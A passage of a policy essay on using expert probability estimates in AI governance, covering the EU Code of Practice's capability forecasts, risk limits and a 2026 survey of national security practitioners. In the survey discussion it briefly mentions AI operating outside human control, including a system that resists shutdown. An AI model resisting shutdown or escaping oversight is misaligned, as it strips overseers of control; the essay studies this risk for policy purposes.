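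Governments can also start with a moderate policy and adjust it as evidence arrives. Keith cites work on such adaptive strategies for climate policy. They suit AI well where a safeguard is easy to strengthen later, but not where the first step is irreversible, such as publishing a model that anyone can download.

Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguards as most effective. They consider such agreement a good sign, and in some cases more useful for decisions than accurate totals. They add that a model covering only some of the ways harm could occur gives a low estimate of the total, which may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Showing that the total is below a safety limit, they argue, requires a cautious upper estimate.

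Some evidence suggests that experts can agree on measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before release. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible. A measure can be effective and feasible but still not worth its cost, so these answers are more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for deciding which measures to adopt.

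### Elicited estimates in rules and company frameworks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows expert elicitation but doesn't require it. Its safety chapter lists expert interviews and panels among the methods developers may use to gather information, alongside web searches and literature reviews. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough, so a company could follow the code without asking an expert for a number.

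The code comes closest to formal forecasting in its rules about timing. Developers must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They must explain their assumptions, but they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. These forecasts are about capabilities and don't directly measure how likely an attack is, but everyone will eventually find out whether they were right. Under the code, developers should also allow a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose models have repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it forecast would therefore have reason to widen the margin.

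CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the code's signatories met in March 2026 and considered combining their estimates into an industry view. It is unclear whether the joint forecasts will appear. If they do, the signatories should also publish their separate forecasts. A median would hide a single company that expected to reach the next tier years before the rest, and regulators may need that company's forecast most.

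CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an account of the following meeting in July, mentions no joint forecast. The participants discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach if competitors release dangerous models. The Commission's AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The clauses also affect what an expert should estimate. If a competitor's model has already raised a risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, an equally capable second model may add very little. A panel that isn't told whether to compare against the risk before or after the competitor's release could report either a fivefold increase or almost none.

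Companies' own safety frameworks make even less use of elicited probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each one, but don't set limits on the risk itself. Jackson and colleagues say the thresholds are largely qualitative and rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Experts may well have helped to choose the thresholds, but a panel's estimate of the chance of an epidemic doesn't by itself trigger anything.

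Murray and colleagues describe a system in which a regulator would set a risk limit for a whole category of harm, work out what share of the category each modelled scenario represents, and require enough safeguards to keep the scenario below that share of the limit. Suppose the limit for AI-enabled cybercrime is $10 billion a year and one scenario represents a twentieth of the category, which gives it a limit of $500 million. If experts' estimates for that scenario run from $400 million to $3 billion, the developer needs no further safeguards under the lowest estimate, but must cut the damage by 83% under the highest. The regulator would have to decide in advance how to combine the estimates, because developers would otherwise choose the method that gave the lowest figure.

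### A survey of national security practitioners

People who might use such estimates in government are also divided. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

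The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The range may be this wide partly because respondents read the question differently. "Outside human control" could describe a system that resists shutdown or one that people have gradually stopped supervising, and 39% of respondents said they were concerned about people gradually ceding agency to AI.

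Other answers suggest that many respondents did not equate loss of control with disaster. While 87% put the chance of losing control within ten years at 10% or more, only one in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 that high, even though that period is much longer. Quoting the 33% as a forecast of catastrophe therefore misuses it.

Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally considered acceptable. This comparison is useful because it sets each person's estimate against their own standard, without averaging across the panel. But the 61% includes people whose two figures were equal, so it doesn't establish the report's claim elsewhere that most respondents think the risk exceeds what they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly descriptive. Their results are good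 evidence of what these practitioners believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

Since respondents disagree so much about acceptable risk, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. This is close to robust choice, and governments could do it without first settling on a probability. In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, argue that more capacity to test AI systems could resolve a different disagreement, about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered and what form it would take. Testing is more likely to settle disputes about what current systems do than disputes that come from different prior views, since even the best near-term questions did little to narrow the disagreement between forecasters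 in the adversarial collaboration. Governments would get more from new testing capacity if they first listed the decisions they expect to face, such as whether to let a company publish a model for download, and asked which test results would change them.
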